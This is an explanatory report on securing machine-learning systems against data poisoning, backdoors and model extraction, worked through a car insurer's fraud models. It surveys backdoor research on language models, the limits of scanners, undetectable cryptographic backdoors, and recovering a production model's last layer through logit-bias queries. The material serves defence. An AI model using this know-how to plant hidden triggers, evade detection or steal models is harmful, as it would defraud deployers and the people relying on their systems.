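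In its own account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that the result helps attackers less than it seems, because their main difficulty is getting documents into the training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

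Work from 2026 has filled some of these gaps. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a harmful behaviour by planting backdoors in AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software. The backdoor made the agent issue a hidden command. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. This supports using the count for more dangerous behaviour too, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. Near the threshold, success also depended on the run's random starting conditions, and the usual training statistics contained no warning sign.

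Results conflict on whether a backdoor survives later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a backdoor during pretraining and then applied three stages of clean post-training. In models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, the backdoor survived when the poisoned documents were written in one style but was much weaker when they were written in another. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the larger size. However, the result shown is for poison at 0.1% of the data, the older and much larger dose, so it doesn't establish that a backdoor planted with 250 documents would survive.

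*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Somewhat reassuringly, a later round of clean training on people's preferences between answers switched it off.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied Anthropic's point about getting documents in. They imagined an attacker who leaves comments on ordinary websites with automated tools. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

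- 3.4% of the crawled pages they sampled had comments
- 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters

The product is about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a training set. Graf and colleagues, allowing for lower odds, give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. They never posted on real sites, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam protection.

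Their calculation also uses the figure of 250 documents from the study by Souly and colleagues, where the documents were far longer. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in that study. Graf and colleagues used much more poisoned text in their own training runs. The lowest dose for their largest model was 0.001% of about 52 billion tokens, or some 520,000 tokens. At about 50 tokens a comment, that is around 10,000 comments, and planting that many would mean trying about 8 million pages at the same odds.

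The effect also faded after instruction training. Graf and colleagues used comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. At the highest dose, these raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, of which 2.6 remained after instruction training. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones. Backdoors may not fade in the same way. Later training can correct a general preference because it shows up in ordinary answers, but clean post-training may never include a backdoor's trigger.

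These results support a working assumption that a small, fixed number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, the stage at which the insurer's garages could influence its language model. The same assumption is well supported for pretraining in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it is doubtful whether a backdoor planted with so few examples would survive post-training.

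### Outnumbering poison with clean data

If the number of poisoned examples matters, part of the NSA's May 2025 guidance needs revising. It recommends adding clean training data, including slightly altered copies of existing examples, to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. This advice applies only when there are few poisoned examples.

Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that adding clean data does little against a backdoor, even when there are few poisoned examples. If the insurer doubles its training data by buying another company's archive, the share of poisoned claims halves but their number stays the same, so the backdoor probably remains. Clean data may even help to hide it. In *SilentCall*, the clean examples kept the backdoor inactive until the trigger appeared. Of 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones,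 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of inputs without the trigger. An owner who tests only ordinary inputs would have little chance of noticing the backdoor.

The advice still makes sense against poison that lowers a model's quality in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with a growing share ε of corrupted text and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. They found approximately

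Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the share does matter. Doubling the dataset with clean text halves ε and divides the damage by 2^a. So a deployer who worries about sloppy or vandalised data should add clean data, but one who worries about a planted trigger shouldn't expect much from it.

Clean data also seems to protect better against poisoning when it comes after the poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned fine-tuning examples first and followed them with clean ones, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 examples. In Pythia's pretraining, the decline was much slower. The insurer shuffles its whole archive for each monthly run, which is the best arrangement for an attacker. It could instead finish each run on claims that its investigators have verified. Nobody has tested this on insurance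 claims, but trying it would take little effort.

### Data written by other models

Deployers increasingly use language models to write training examples. The insurer might do this to get more claim letters without exposing real customers' data. Training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher") is called *distillation*.

A student model can copy its teacher's mistakes, which someone who reads the data may catch. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described a risk that reading the data doesn't reveal. They gave a teacher a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers also came to prefer owls. A teacher could pass on harmful tendencies in the same way, through data that looks harmless. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden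 signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. According to Nature Asia's press summary of the paper, they also said that the traits they tested were simplistic and that the mechanism was still unclear.

Others have since questioned how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, an inexpensive fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't publish details of its fine-tuning service, where the effect had shown up reliably. If the paper is right, the problem is narrower than it first seemed, but a company that fine-tunes on a budget may well be using LoRA.

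Other work suggests the effect is harder to screen for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found with favourite colours that a student may pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one, so testing only for the teacher's known quirks could miss it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that the transfer could happen by accident or serve as a poisoning attack, and that people can't see the patterns in the data. According to the review of this research in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), some methods can pick out the suspicious part of a dataset. Another method stops a student from showing the trait when only a minority of several datasets carry it, but doesn't stop the student from learning it.

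No attack of this kind on a deployed system is known. But because of the shared-base condition, the insurer can take the easy precaution of generating synthetic letters with a model from a different family than the one it fine-tunes. If it buys the letters, it should ask the seller which model wrote them.

### Counting what one garage can write

The insurer's 100 undetected frauds a year looked negligible as a share of its automatic payments, but the number looks more serious because poisoning has worked in experiments with tens or hundreds of training examples. The insurer should estimate how many examples any one party can place in its training data and compare that with the numbers used in those experiments.

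With 40,000 automatic payments a year and 400 garages, the average garage submits 100 of the paid claims. Suppose one garage pads all of its invoices and gives them a common feature, such as an unusual phrase in the repair description. At a 20% success rate, 20 padded invoices enter the archive as genuine each year. If the garage learns what passes and succeeds 80% of the time, 80 enter, which is within the range of 50 to 90 poisoned examples that worked on GPT-3.5-turbo. The garage also loses nothing by trying, since the insurer pays it for every poisoned example that gets through.

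The comparison is loose. In the experiments, the attacker wrote both the input and the desired answer and often used a trigger that never occurs in normal text, whereas a garage writes only the input and depends on the insurer to label it genuine. The insurer's photograph classifier is also a different kind of model from those in the fine-tuning experiments. Still, if the phrase did become a working trigger, the garage could collect on 100 fraudulent claims a year at $1,500 each, or $150,000. That equals the insurer's optimistic estimate of its losses from all doctored claims, and the fraud would continue until somebody noticed.

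The insurer can reduce the count by limiting how many automatically paid claims it trains on from each garage. A limit of ten a year would keep any one garage well below the numbers in the experiments, but it would leave only 4,000 of the 40,000 claims for training. A limit of 25 would leave 10,000, but two garages working together could then reach 50. Neither limit needs to apply to claims that a handler has examined, because these are harder for a garage to poison and more useful for training.

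## Admitting, checking and recording training data

A yearly limit on claims from each garage restricts how much poison any one of them can add, but poison below the limit still gets in. The insurer therefore needs a routine that every new batch goes through:

1. Write an acquisition policy that says which sources are acceptable and what each must supply.
2. Hold new data in quarantine on an isolated system.
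3. Compare each file's hash with the one its publisher gave.
4. Remove duplicates and filter out suspicious examples.
5. Sign the data that remain.
6. Enter them in an append-only provenance record, where people can add entries but not change old ones.
7. Check the record when training starts, and abort the training if the check fails.
8. Test the new model on trusted held-out examples.
9. Keep earlier approved models, so that the insurer can roll back to one.

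Most of this routine appears in two sets of joint guidance from government cyber-security agencies. The NSA and its partners issued *AI Data Security* in May 2025. NCSC-NZ issued *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, on supply-chain risks, in March 2026 with Australian, British, American and other agencies. The later guidance states that *AI Data Security* "confirmed" that attackers already poison training data. *AI Data Security* does say so in general terms, but its worked examples are the expired-domain and timed-edit attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2023.

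### Before the data reach the archive

The acquisition policy should follow the NSA guidance and avoid web-crawled data that the organisation can't check. Crawled pages have no curator who might notice a malicious edit, and no original version to check a hash against. Organisations that use them anyway should look for consensus, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. This makes poisoning harder, though someone with automated commenting tools can repeat a message on many sites too. Under this policy, the insurer would stop using data from the motoring forums, but it can't stop using data from the garages, which are its most likely poisoners.

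NCSC-NZ recommends quarantining outside data on dedicated, isolated machines, scanning it automatically, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of changes from Australia's cyber centre, ASD's ACSC, lists this advice as new in March 2026. Isolation mainly protects against malicious code. Purchased models need isolation as much as datasets do, because a model's file can contain code that runs when somebody opens it. File formats that hold only the model's weights avoid that problem.

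No scan will detect a padded invoice, but if the insurer keeps new claims out of training for three months, customers and handlers have time to discover some of the frauds before the models learn from them. The delay also means that the models learn about new cars and repair methods three months late.

A hash check detects changes made to a file after publication, such as by the buyer of an expired domain. NCSC-NZ points out that it verifies the data only against the source, so an image poisoned before publication passes. The check is also useless if an attacker controls a server that holds both the file and its hash. The garages' claims have no earlier published version to compare with, so a hash that the insurer computes on arrival protects only against tampering inside the company.

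The NSA guidance recommends removing near-duplicates as well as exact copies, mostly because repetition distorts training. Deduplication would also catch a poisoner who submits the same photograph five times, but not one who rewords each invoice. Anomaly detectors can then remove statistically unusual examples. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested ready-made text scanners on 100 clean prompts and 100 poisoned variants for each kind of trigger. When the trigger replaced letters with lookalike characters, a scanner for gibberish flagged 70% of the prompts. When the trigger was an inserted word, every scanner missed almost all of the prompts.

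A garage's trigger would be an odd but meaningful phrase in a repair description. A stricter filter would mostly remove honest but rare claims, such as those for vintage cars. The NSA guidance calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe a method.

### The record and the training gate

Under the NSA guidance, an organisation signs the original data, and anyone who later revises them signs the revision, so each version can be traced to whoever signed it. A dishonest claims handler can still put a valid signature on a false verdict, but the signature will identify the handler once the fraud is discovered.

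The signed entries go into an append-only record, so that no one person can alter the data without leaving a trace. A new entry documents any lasting change, even cropping a photograph. The guidance notes that an organisation may have to delete old material, which is difficult with an append-only record. The insurer could log the deletion without keeping the content.

For each claim, the record should name the garage, the person or model that gave the verdict, and the version of the model that scored it. Most companies would probably leave out the model version, but the insurer will need it to clean up after a data-poisoning attack.

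When a training run opens the database, the software verifies the database's cryptographic credentials. If verification fails, the NSA guidance says to abort the training and audit the whole database. This check prevents training on data that an engineer has edited directly in the database, provided that the engineer can't override it. It doesn't detect poisoned data that arrived through the proper channel, was hashed on arrival and has a correct entry in the record.

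### Testing the retrained model

Papernot suggests comparing each retrained model with the current one, which requires reference data that nobody has poisoned. NCSC-NZ warns that the comparison is invalid if the reference data are compromised. The insurer should therefore build its reference set from claims that two investigators have checked independently, and never from claims it paid automatically.

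Such a test detects general damage, but it would almost certainly miss a backdoor, even if a few of the trusted claims carried the trigger. Suppose the trusted set has 1,000 claims and the model gets 95% of them right. Chance alone would typically move that result by about 0.7 percentage points (one standard error) between sets of this size. If a garage used its trigger on 100 of the 40,000 automatic payments, a trusted set drawn in the same proportion would contain two or three such claims, or about 0.25 percentage points of the result. A real trusted set would probably contain none, since investigators rarely see claims that the models pass.

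Comparing the outputs of models trained on different data is more promising. NCSC-NZ recommends training several models on different subsets and investigating any subset whose model produces different results from the rest, though it notes that the expense may not suit low-risk systems. The insurer could train a model without the claims of 20 particular garages and run it on those garages' latest claims. If one of the 20 has planted a trigger, this model should rate that garage's invoices as noticeably more suspicious than a model trained on all the claims would. Covering all 400 garages would take 20 extra training runs.

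The NSA guidance also gives a rule of thumb for monitoring a model after launch. A slow change in performance is probably due to *drift*, the ordinary divergence of real inputs from the training data, but an attack is more likely if the change is abrupt. The rule fails for a backdoor, which doesn't affect any measurement until a claim carries the trigger. Even then, the effect may not be visible in the insurer's statistics, because the insurer counts every automatically paid claim as a correct prediction.

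Abrupt changes often have harmless causes, too. The guidance's list of causes of drift includes a corporate merger and a switch from miles to kilometres in the incoming data, both of which can happen overnight.

### A vote that a few examples cannot overturn

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a way to limit the damage from a poisoned example that gets past these checks. The method splits the training data into k parts with no examples in common, trains a separate model on each part, and has the k models vote on every input. Which part an example goes into depends only on that example, so adding one doesn't move any of the others.

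An inserted example lands in one part and can change one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 2. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then after r insertions:

lead ≥ n₁ − n₂ − 2r

The verdict does not change as long as the lead is above zero, or exactly zero if ties go to the original winner. The largest r for which this holds gives a certificate, which is a proof that no r insertions can change this verdict, whatever they contain. The same argument applies to deletions.

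Suppose the insurer's photograph classifier consists of 220 such models, and on one claim 160 vote "genuine" and 60 vote "fraudulent". Fifty insertions, each flipping a different model's vote, would produce a tie at 110 votes each. The verdict therefore stays "genuine" after up to 50 insertions if ties go to "genuine", or up to 49 if ties go to "fraudulent", which is the safer rule here. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion and can affect two models, so under the safer rule the verdict stays "genuine" after up to 24 alterations.

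A garage limited to 25 training claims a year could not have changed this verdict. Two such garages working together could submit 50 in a year, one more than the certificate covers. Without a limit, the garage that gets 80 padded invoices into the archive is well over the certificate's limit.

The guarantee can extend to backdoors because *Deep Partition Aggregation* certifies the prediction for the claim as submitted, including any trigger. However, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protects the owner only if the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poisoned data. Otherwise, the trigger is an adversarial example. A certified prediction can also be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the poisoned data didn't determine it.

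The published results are now dated, but they show the method's trade-offs. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions that provably leave the correct prediction unchanged for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Parts (k) | Images per model | Median certificate | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote |
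|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 76.97% | 95.85% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 49.54% | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 56.39% | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 35.17% | 55.65% |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 784 | 20 | 73.94% | 89.20% |
| GTSRB | 100 | about 392 | 4 | 35.64% | 55.90% |

Each model is trained on only 1/k of the data, which makes it less accurate, and the vote makes up for only part of that loss. With k models the certificate can never exceed k/2, so a large certificate requires many parts. On the photographs, however, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered the accuracy, and it also lowered the median certificate because the weaker models agreed less often.

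A version of the method for attackers who can change only labels did far better. Each of its models learns from every image but receives only a share of the labels. With the labels split into 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, it certified the median image against 392 changed labels at 89.02% accuracy. This version would address the insurer's worry about dishonest handlers, who write the verdicts, but it would not cover photographs altered by the garages that supply them.

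With 220 parts, each of the insurer's models would train on about 180 automatically paid claims a year, which is probably too few for photographs of car damage. Training time is less of an obstacle because each model uses little data. Levine and Feizi trained each of the 50 CIFAR-10 models in about a minute and a half. But every prediction requires running all 220 models.

The insurer could also assign claims to parts by garage, so that all of one garage's invoices are in the same part. However many invoices a garage pads, it can then change only one vote. The proof still holds because the garage's identity is part of the claim record, as long as a garage can't file under another's name. With 40 parts of ten garages each, the outcome of a 30-to-10 vote would stay the same even if nine garages colluded, provided ties go to "fraudulent". Levine and Feizi divided images by the sum of their pixel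 values, so the insurer would have to test how accurate models trained on ten garages' claims are.

Later work has improved partition voting without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models in a planned way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models use their data as efficiently as possible. In that case, improving how models learn from small datasets would help more than improving the voting method.

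The proof assumes the parts share nothing an attacker has tampered with. If all 220 models start from one purchased base model, a backdoor in that base can affect every model's vote.

### What a malicious supplier can hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether a customer could detect a backdoor that its supplier had planted. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor, then sells applicants instructions for changing a few insignificant digits in the loan amount so that the bank approves the loan. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds nothing wrong, because no ordinary application contains the right digits.

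"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier if the customer can only query the model. The altered model checks each input for a hidden digital signature and gives the supplier's chosen answer when it finds a valid one. Without the secret key, no feasible amount of querying will find an input on which the altered and original models differ. Even someone who has seen inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make a new one. The proof assumes only that digital signatures are secure, which online banking also relies on.

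If the bank also has the parameters and the training data, it might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. For this case, the proof covers only certain networks with one hidden layer that compute randomly chosen features of the input. The supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's initial random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. One version of the proof relies on lattice problems, which also underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

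The proofs don't show that any supplier has done this. They concern someone who controls the training itself, which in the insurer's table of attackers means the supplier or an intruder there, so they don't apply to the garages. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable in principle, because poisoned examples leave statistical traces.

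The lattice version also has a weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later reported that someone without the key can produce adversarial examples at least as strong as the backdoor's, so the key gives the supplier no advantage. The paper also mentions an extension to some language models that is too inefficient to be practical.

Their own construction works for deep networks and makes a stronger promise. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The network must meet three conditions:

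- its first layer is a fixed random projection that compresses the input
- the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are

The backdoor's effect is also narrower. For any input, the key holder can make a second, very different input that the network treats as almost the same, but they can't make the network give any answer they choose. Few companies build classifiers with a frozen random first layer, so the insurer isn't exposed to this particular backdoor today. But no test of a supplier's model, however thorough, can rule out every backdoor.

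### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a customer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without checking for germs first. The paper credits this comparison to Or Zamir.

In the lecture *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026) explained the method with a faulty calculator. To compute 595 + 1431 safely, the user picks a random number r and has the calculator work out 595 + r, then 1431 − r, then the sum of the two results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. Whoever built in the fault may have targeted that exact sum, but the user gives the calculator only random ones. If it gets 15% of calculations wrong, independently of one another, all three steps succeed about 61% of the time, so the correct answer soon has a clear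 majority.

The trick works because addition has a known structure that links the answer for one input to the answers for others. In Vafa's next example, the correct answers follow a polynomial of degree d. The defender queries the model at d + 1 random points on a line through the input and uses the answers to calculate the value at the input itself. This works even if the model is wrong on up to 1/(3(d + 1)) of all inputs, which is one in nine for a quadratic. The chance that any of the d + 1 queries gets a wrong answer is then at most a third, and repeating the procedure lowers the chance of a wrong final result.

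Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the approach works when the true answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or one further class, which includes shallow decision trees. They also prove that some assumption about the true answers is necessary. No one knows such a formula for deciding whether a photograph of a dented door belongs to a fraudulent claim. The result might help the insurer with a simple score based on repair cost and vehicle age, but not with its photograph classifier or its language model.

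A defender needs no such formula to add random noise to each input and average the answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues found that this defence works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes an input. A supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it.

The customer can also demand proof that the supplier trained the model honestly. Since the backdoor for the simple networks is in the random numbers, the customer would have to supply those numbers or verify how the supplier drew them. NCSC-NZ recommends a related but less demanding check, the *reproducible build*. The supplier provides the components and instructions, and the customer rebuilds the model and compares hashes. However, if the instructions include the supplier's random numbers, the rebuilt model will contain the same backdoor.

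### How well backdoor scanners work

Most attackers won't use cryptography to hide a backdoor, so a scanner that finds cruder ones is still useful. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced one for models whose parameters are available. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise their training data. It has the model generate text freely, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them as possible triggers by how they affect the model's outputs and internal attention.

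*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of a scanner that checks models for backdoors. The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

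Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

Two later tests exposed a more serious limit. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) built a backdoor that responds to a topic, an obsession with Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. When it sampled 512 pieces of free text from the model, as Microsoft's scanner would, only one had anything to do with the backdoor.

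*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released scanner, which also reconstructs triggers, on 18 models poisoned to treat certain names differently, with no separate trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 included fragments of the biased text. On a public model with an ordinary trigger, it ranked the right phrase first. It extracted nothing from two other models whose triggers worked every time. Their makers had trained them only to produce the answers, not to reproduce the prompts, so the models would have memorised little of the trigger. Poisoned data from a garage could easily resemble the cases the scanner missed, since "any claim from this garage" is a pattern without a trigger phrase.

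For the largest of these tests, reported in *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and does not know the trigger. Methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and instead found general-purpose strings that break the model's safety training.

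A simple search did much better. The researchers tried about 24,000 random words and word fragments on some 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had put the trigger in the pool themselves, while a defender would have to guess it to include it. Each search also takes about 3.6 million answers from the model, and trying all pairs of the same fragments would multiply that by 24,000. Most of the models had poison in 10% of their fine-tuning data, far more than an attacker who relies on a few hundred examples would plant.

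Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor. However, some poisoned models became unusually easy to talk out of their safety rules in general, so this behaviour is a reason for suspicion. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reaches a similar position and recommends several overlapping defences. The US government research programme it covers began by trying to detect backdoored models and later put more emphasis on limiting the harm.

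The insurer should still scan the purchased language model, because a hit would be valuable and a scan costs little compared with a fraud. A clean scan should change very little, and is no reason to raise the $2,000 limit on automatic payments.

### Recovering from a poisoning

When the insurer discovers that a garage has poisoned its archive, it should first stop automatic payments for claims that might carry the trigger and then restore an earlier model. It can choose that model from a registry of versions it has verified, tested and approved, which NCSC-NZ recommends keeping. Last month's version is unlikely to be clean, however. A garage that gets 80 padded invoices into the archive over a year adds about seven a month, so every model approved after the first few months may contain part of the backdoor. A year-old model would be safer but would not have been trained on the year's new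 cars.

A better course is to use the old model only as a stopgap while training a new one without the garage's claims, which the provenance record makes easy to find. The insurer must also recheck claims from other garages that it paid automatically using the poisoned versions, since the same trigger may have spread. The model version in each claim's record shows which claims these are. If the insurer has divided its training data by garage, it can remove one garage by retraining one model out of 40, but it must still correct any later claims that the poisoned model helped to approve.

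Training should restart from the supplier's original model or from a version that predates the poison. Continuing from the poisoned model saves time, but the backdoor may survive. NCSC-NZ lists pruning (deleting parts of the network), compression and fine-tuning as ways to disrupt malicious changes, though they often reduce performance. Further training on clean examples weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* judges that ordinary safety fine-tuning isn't a dependable way to remove backdoors. More specialised training worked better in the models that researchers tested, even when the researchers didn't know the trigger. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors persist through further training.

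If the language model was already poisoned when the insurer bought it, the insurer cannot use its own records to retrain it, because it has neither the supplier's data nor the money to repeat the pretraining. It needs a corrected model from the supplier or one from another supplier. The purchase contract should specify how quickly the supplier must report a compromise, and the insurer should keep its fine-tuning data in a form that it can apply to another base model.

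## Limiting what each answer reveals

A model's answers depend on its parameters, so someone who collects enough answers can infer the parameters and sometimes the training data. The insurer has to answer its 400 garages, but it can choose how much information each answer contains.

### How 21 answers can give away a model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little it can take. Their simplest case is logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant β, and squeezes the total into a probability s between 0 and 1:

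s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β))

The attacker chooses the x values and sees s. Undoing the squeeze turns each answer into a linear equation:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

The unknowns are the d weights and β, so d + 1 exact answers determine them, as long as no query is a combination of the others.

Suppose the insurer also scored claims with a logistic regression on 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the policy is less than a month old (the model and its scores are invented). A rival with a garage's account submits a claim with all 20 features set to "no" and gets a score of 0.05. The intercept is therefore β = ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.944. The rival then changes only the first feature to "yes", and the score rises to 0.20. Since ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.386, the first weight is −1.386 + 2.944 = 1.558. Repeating this for the other 19 features gives the rival the whole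 model in 21 queries.

At Google's minimum 2016 price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, those 21 answers would have cost about a cent. If the API rejects artificial claims, 21 real ones work just as well, provided they vary enough. The number of answers needed doesn't depend on the size of the insurer's archive, because a model trained on a million claims has the same 21 unknowns as one trained on a thousand.

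Tramèr and colleagues tried this on commercial services, attacking only models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a model on Amazon's service that read handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Small neural networks took more work to copy. One with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with it more than 99.9% of the time.

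Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions, don't produce equations to solve. But each endpoint of a tree tends to have its own precise confidence value, so the researchers used that value to identify the endpoint and changed one feature at a time to see when the value changed. Some services also answered queries with features missing, which greatly reduced the number of queries needed, from 101,057 to 29,609 for one large tree. An API that rejects incomplete claims removes this shortcut with little inconvenience to anyone who submits complete ones.

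If the API returns only "paid" or "referred", each answer shows only which side of a dividing line the claim is on. The attacker can still find the line by testing claims between a paid one and a referred one, halving the gap each time. This works for features with intermediate values, such as repair cost. Enough points on the line reveal the weights up to a common factor. Doubling every weight and β would not move any claim across the line, so an attacker who sees only labels can reproduce the model's verdicts but not its scores.

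For logistic regression, this attack took 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as solving the equations. A less exact method, which repeatedly retrains a copy on the inputs where its predictions are least certain, reached 99% agreement after 827 queries. At 50 times as many queries, copying the insurer's 20-feature model would take about 1,050 instead of 21. An average garage, with 100 automatically paid claims a year, would need ten years of ordinary business to collect 1,050 answers, compared with a few months for 21. A rival could go faster by inventing claims, but each one might draw an investigator's attention.

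### What counts as a copy

"Stealing a model" can mean three things. An attacker may recover the model's parameters. They may instead build a *high-fidelity* copy, which can have different parameters but gives the same predictions as the original, including its mistakes. Or they may build a copy that is about as accurate as the original but doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes. If the insurer's model and such a copy are each right on 95% of claims but err on different ones, they disagree on 10% of claims.

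A fraudster wants fidelity because they hope to exploit the original model's mistakes. A rival insurer would be satisfied with similar accuracy, which it can get by distillation. The copying campaigns disclosed in 2026 appear to have had the same aim. Hiding scores does little to prevent this kind of copying when the answers are text, because the copier can train on the text itself.

How closely a copy matches the original model also depends on the inputs used to compare them. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement on realistic test examples and on inputs drawn evenly from everything the model could accept. When the models returned only labels, their copies of small neural networks matched on 99.16% of the realistic inputs and 98.24% of the others, after an average of 108,200 queries. They were unsure whether going further would cost less than paying for the predictions.

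### Recovering a language model's last layer

Large language models have too many parameters for anyone to solve for all of them this way, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered one layer precisely enough to concern the providers.

A language model chooses its next token from a vocabulary of, say, 100,000, and gives each token a score. Most of the network turns the prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p), where h is the model's *hidden width*. The last layer is a table W with one row per token and h columns, and it turns those numbers into scores:

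scores = W × g(p)

All 100,000 scores therefore depend on only h numbers. In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, each answer is a list of five scores. Once the attacker has two independent lists, every further list is a weighted sum of those two, so the attacker can infer that the width is 2. With a real model, the attacker sends random prompts until every new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, that happened after 2,048 lists.

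The same lists reveal the last layer up to a linear change. The attacker gets W × G, where G is an unknown table with h rows and h columns. A model with W × G as its last layer and G⁻¹ × g(p) before it would produce the same scores as the original, so the attacker cannot tell the two models apart from the scores alone.

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list. However, several returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and also let users add a *bias* to any token's score. Stanford CS 155's *AI security*, a university lecture, gives the ordinary reason for offering both, which is to let customers constrain what a model writes. An attacker can add a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushes them into the top five alongside the usual favourite, R. If y is the log-probability that the API returns and z the original score, then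 for each boosted token i:

z_i − z_R = (y_i − B) − y_R

Repeating this for other tokens fills in the list, apart from a constant that doesn't matter.

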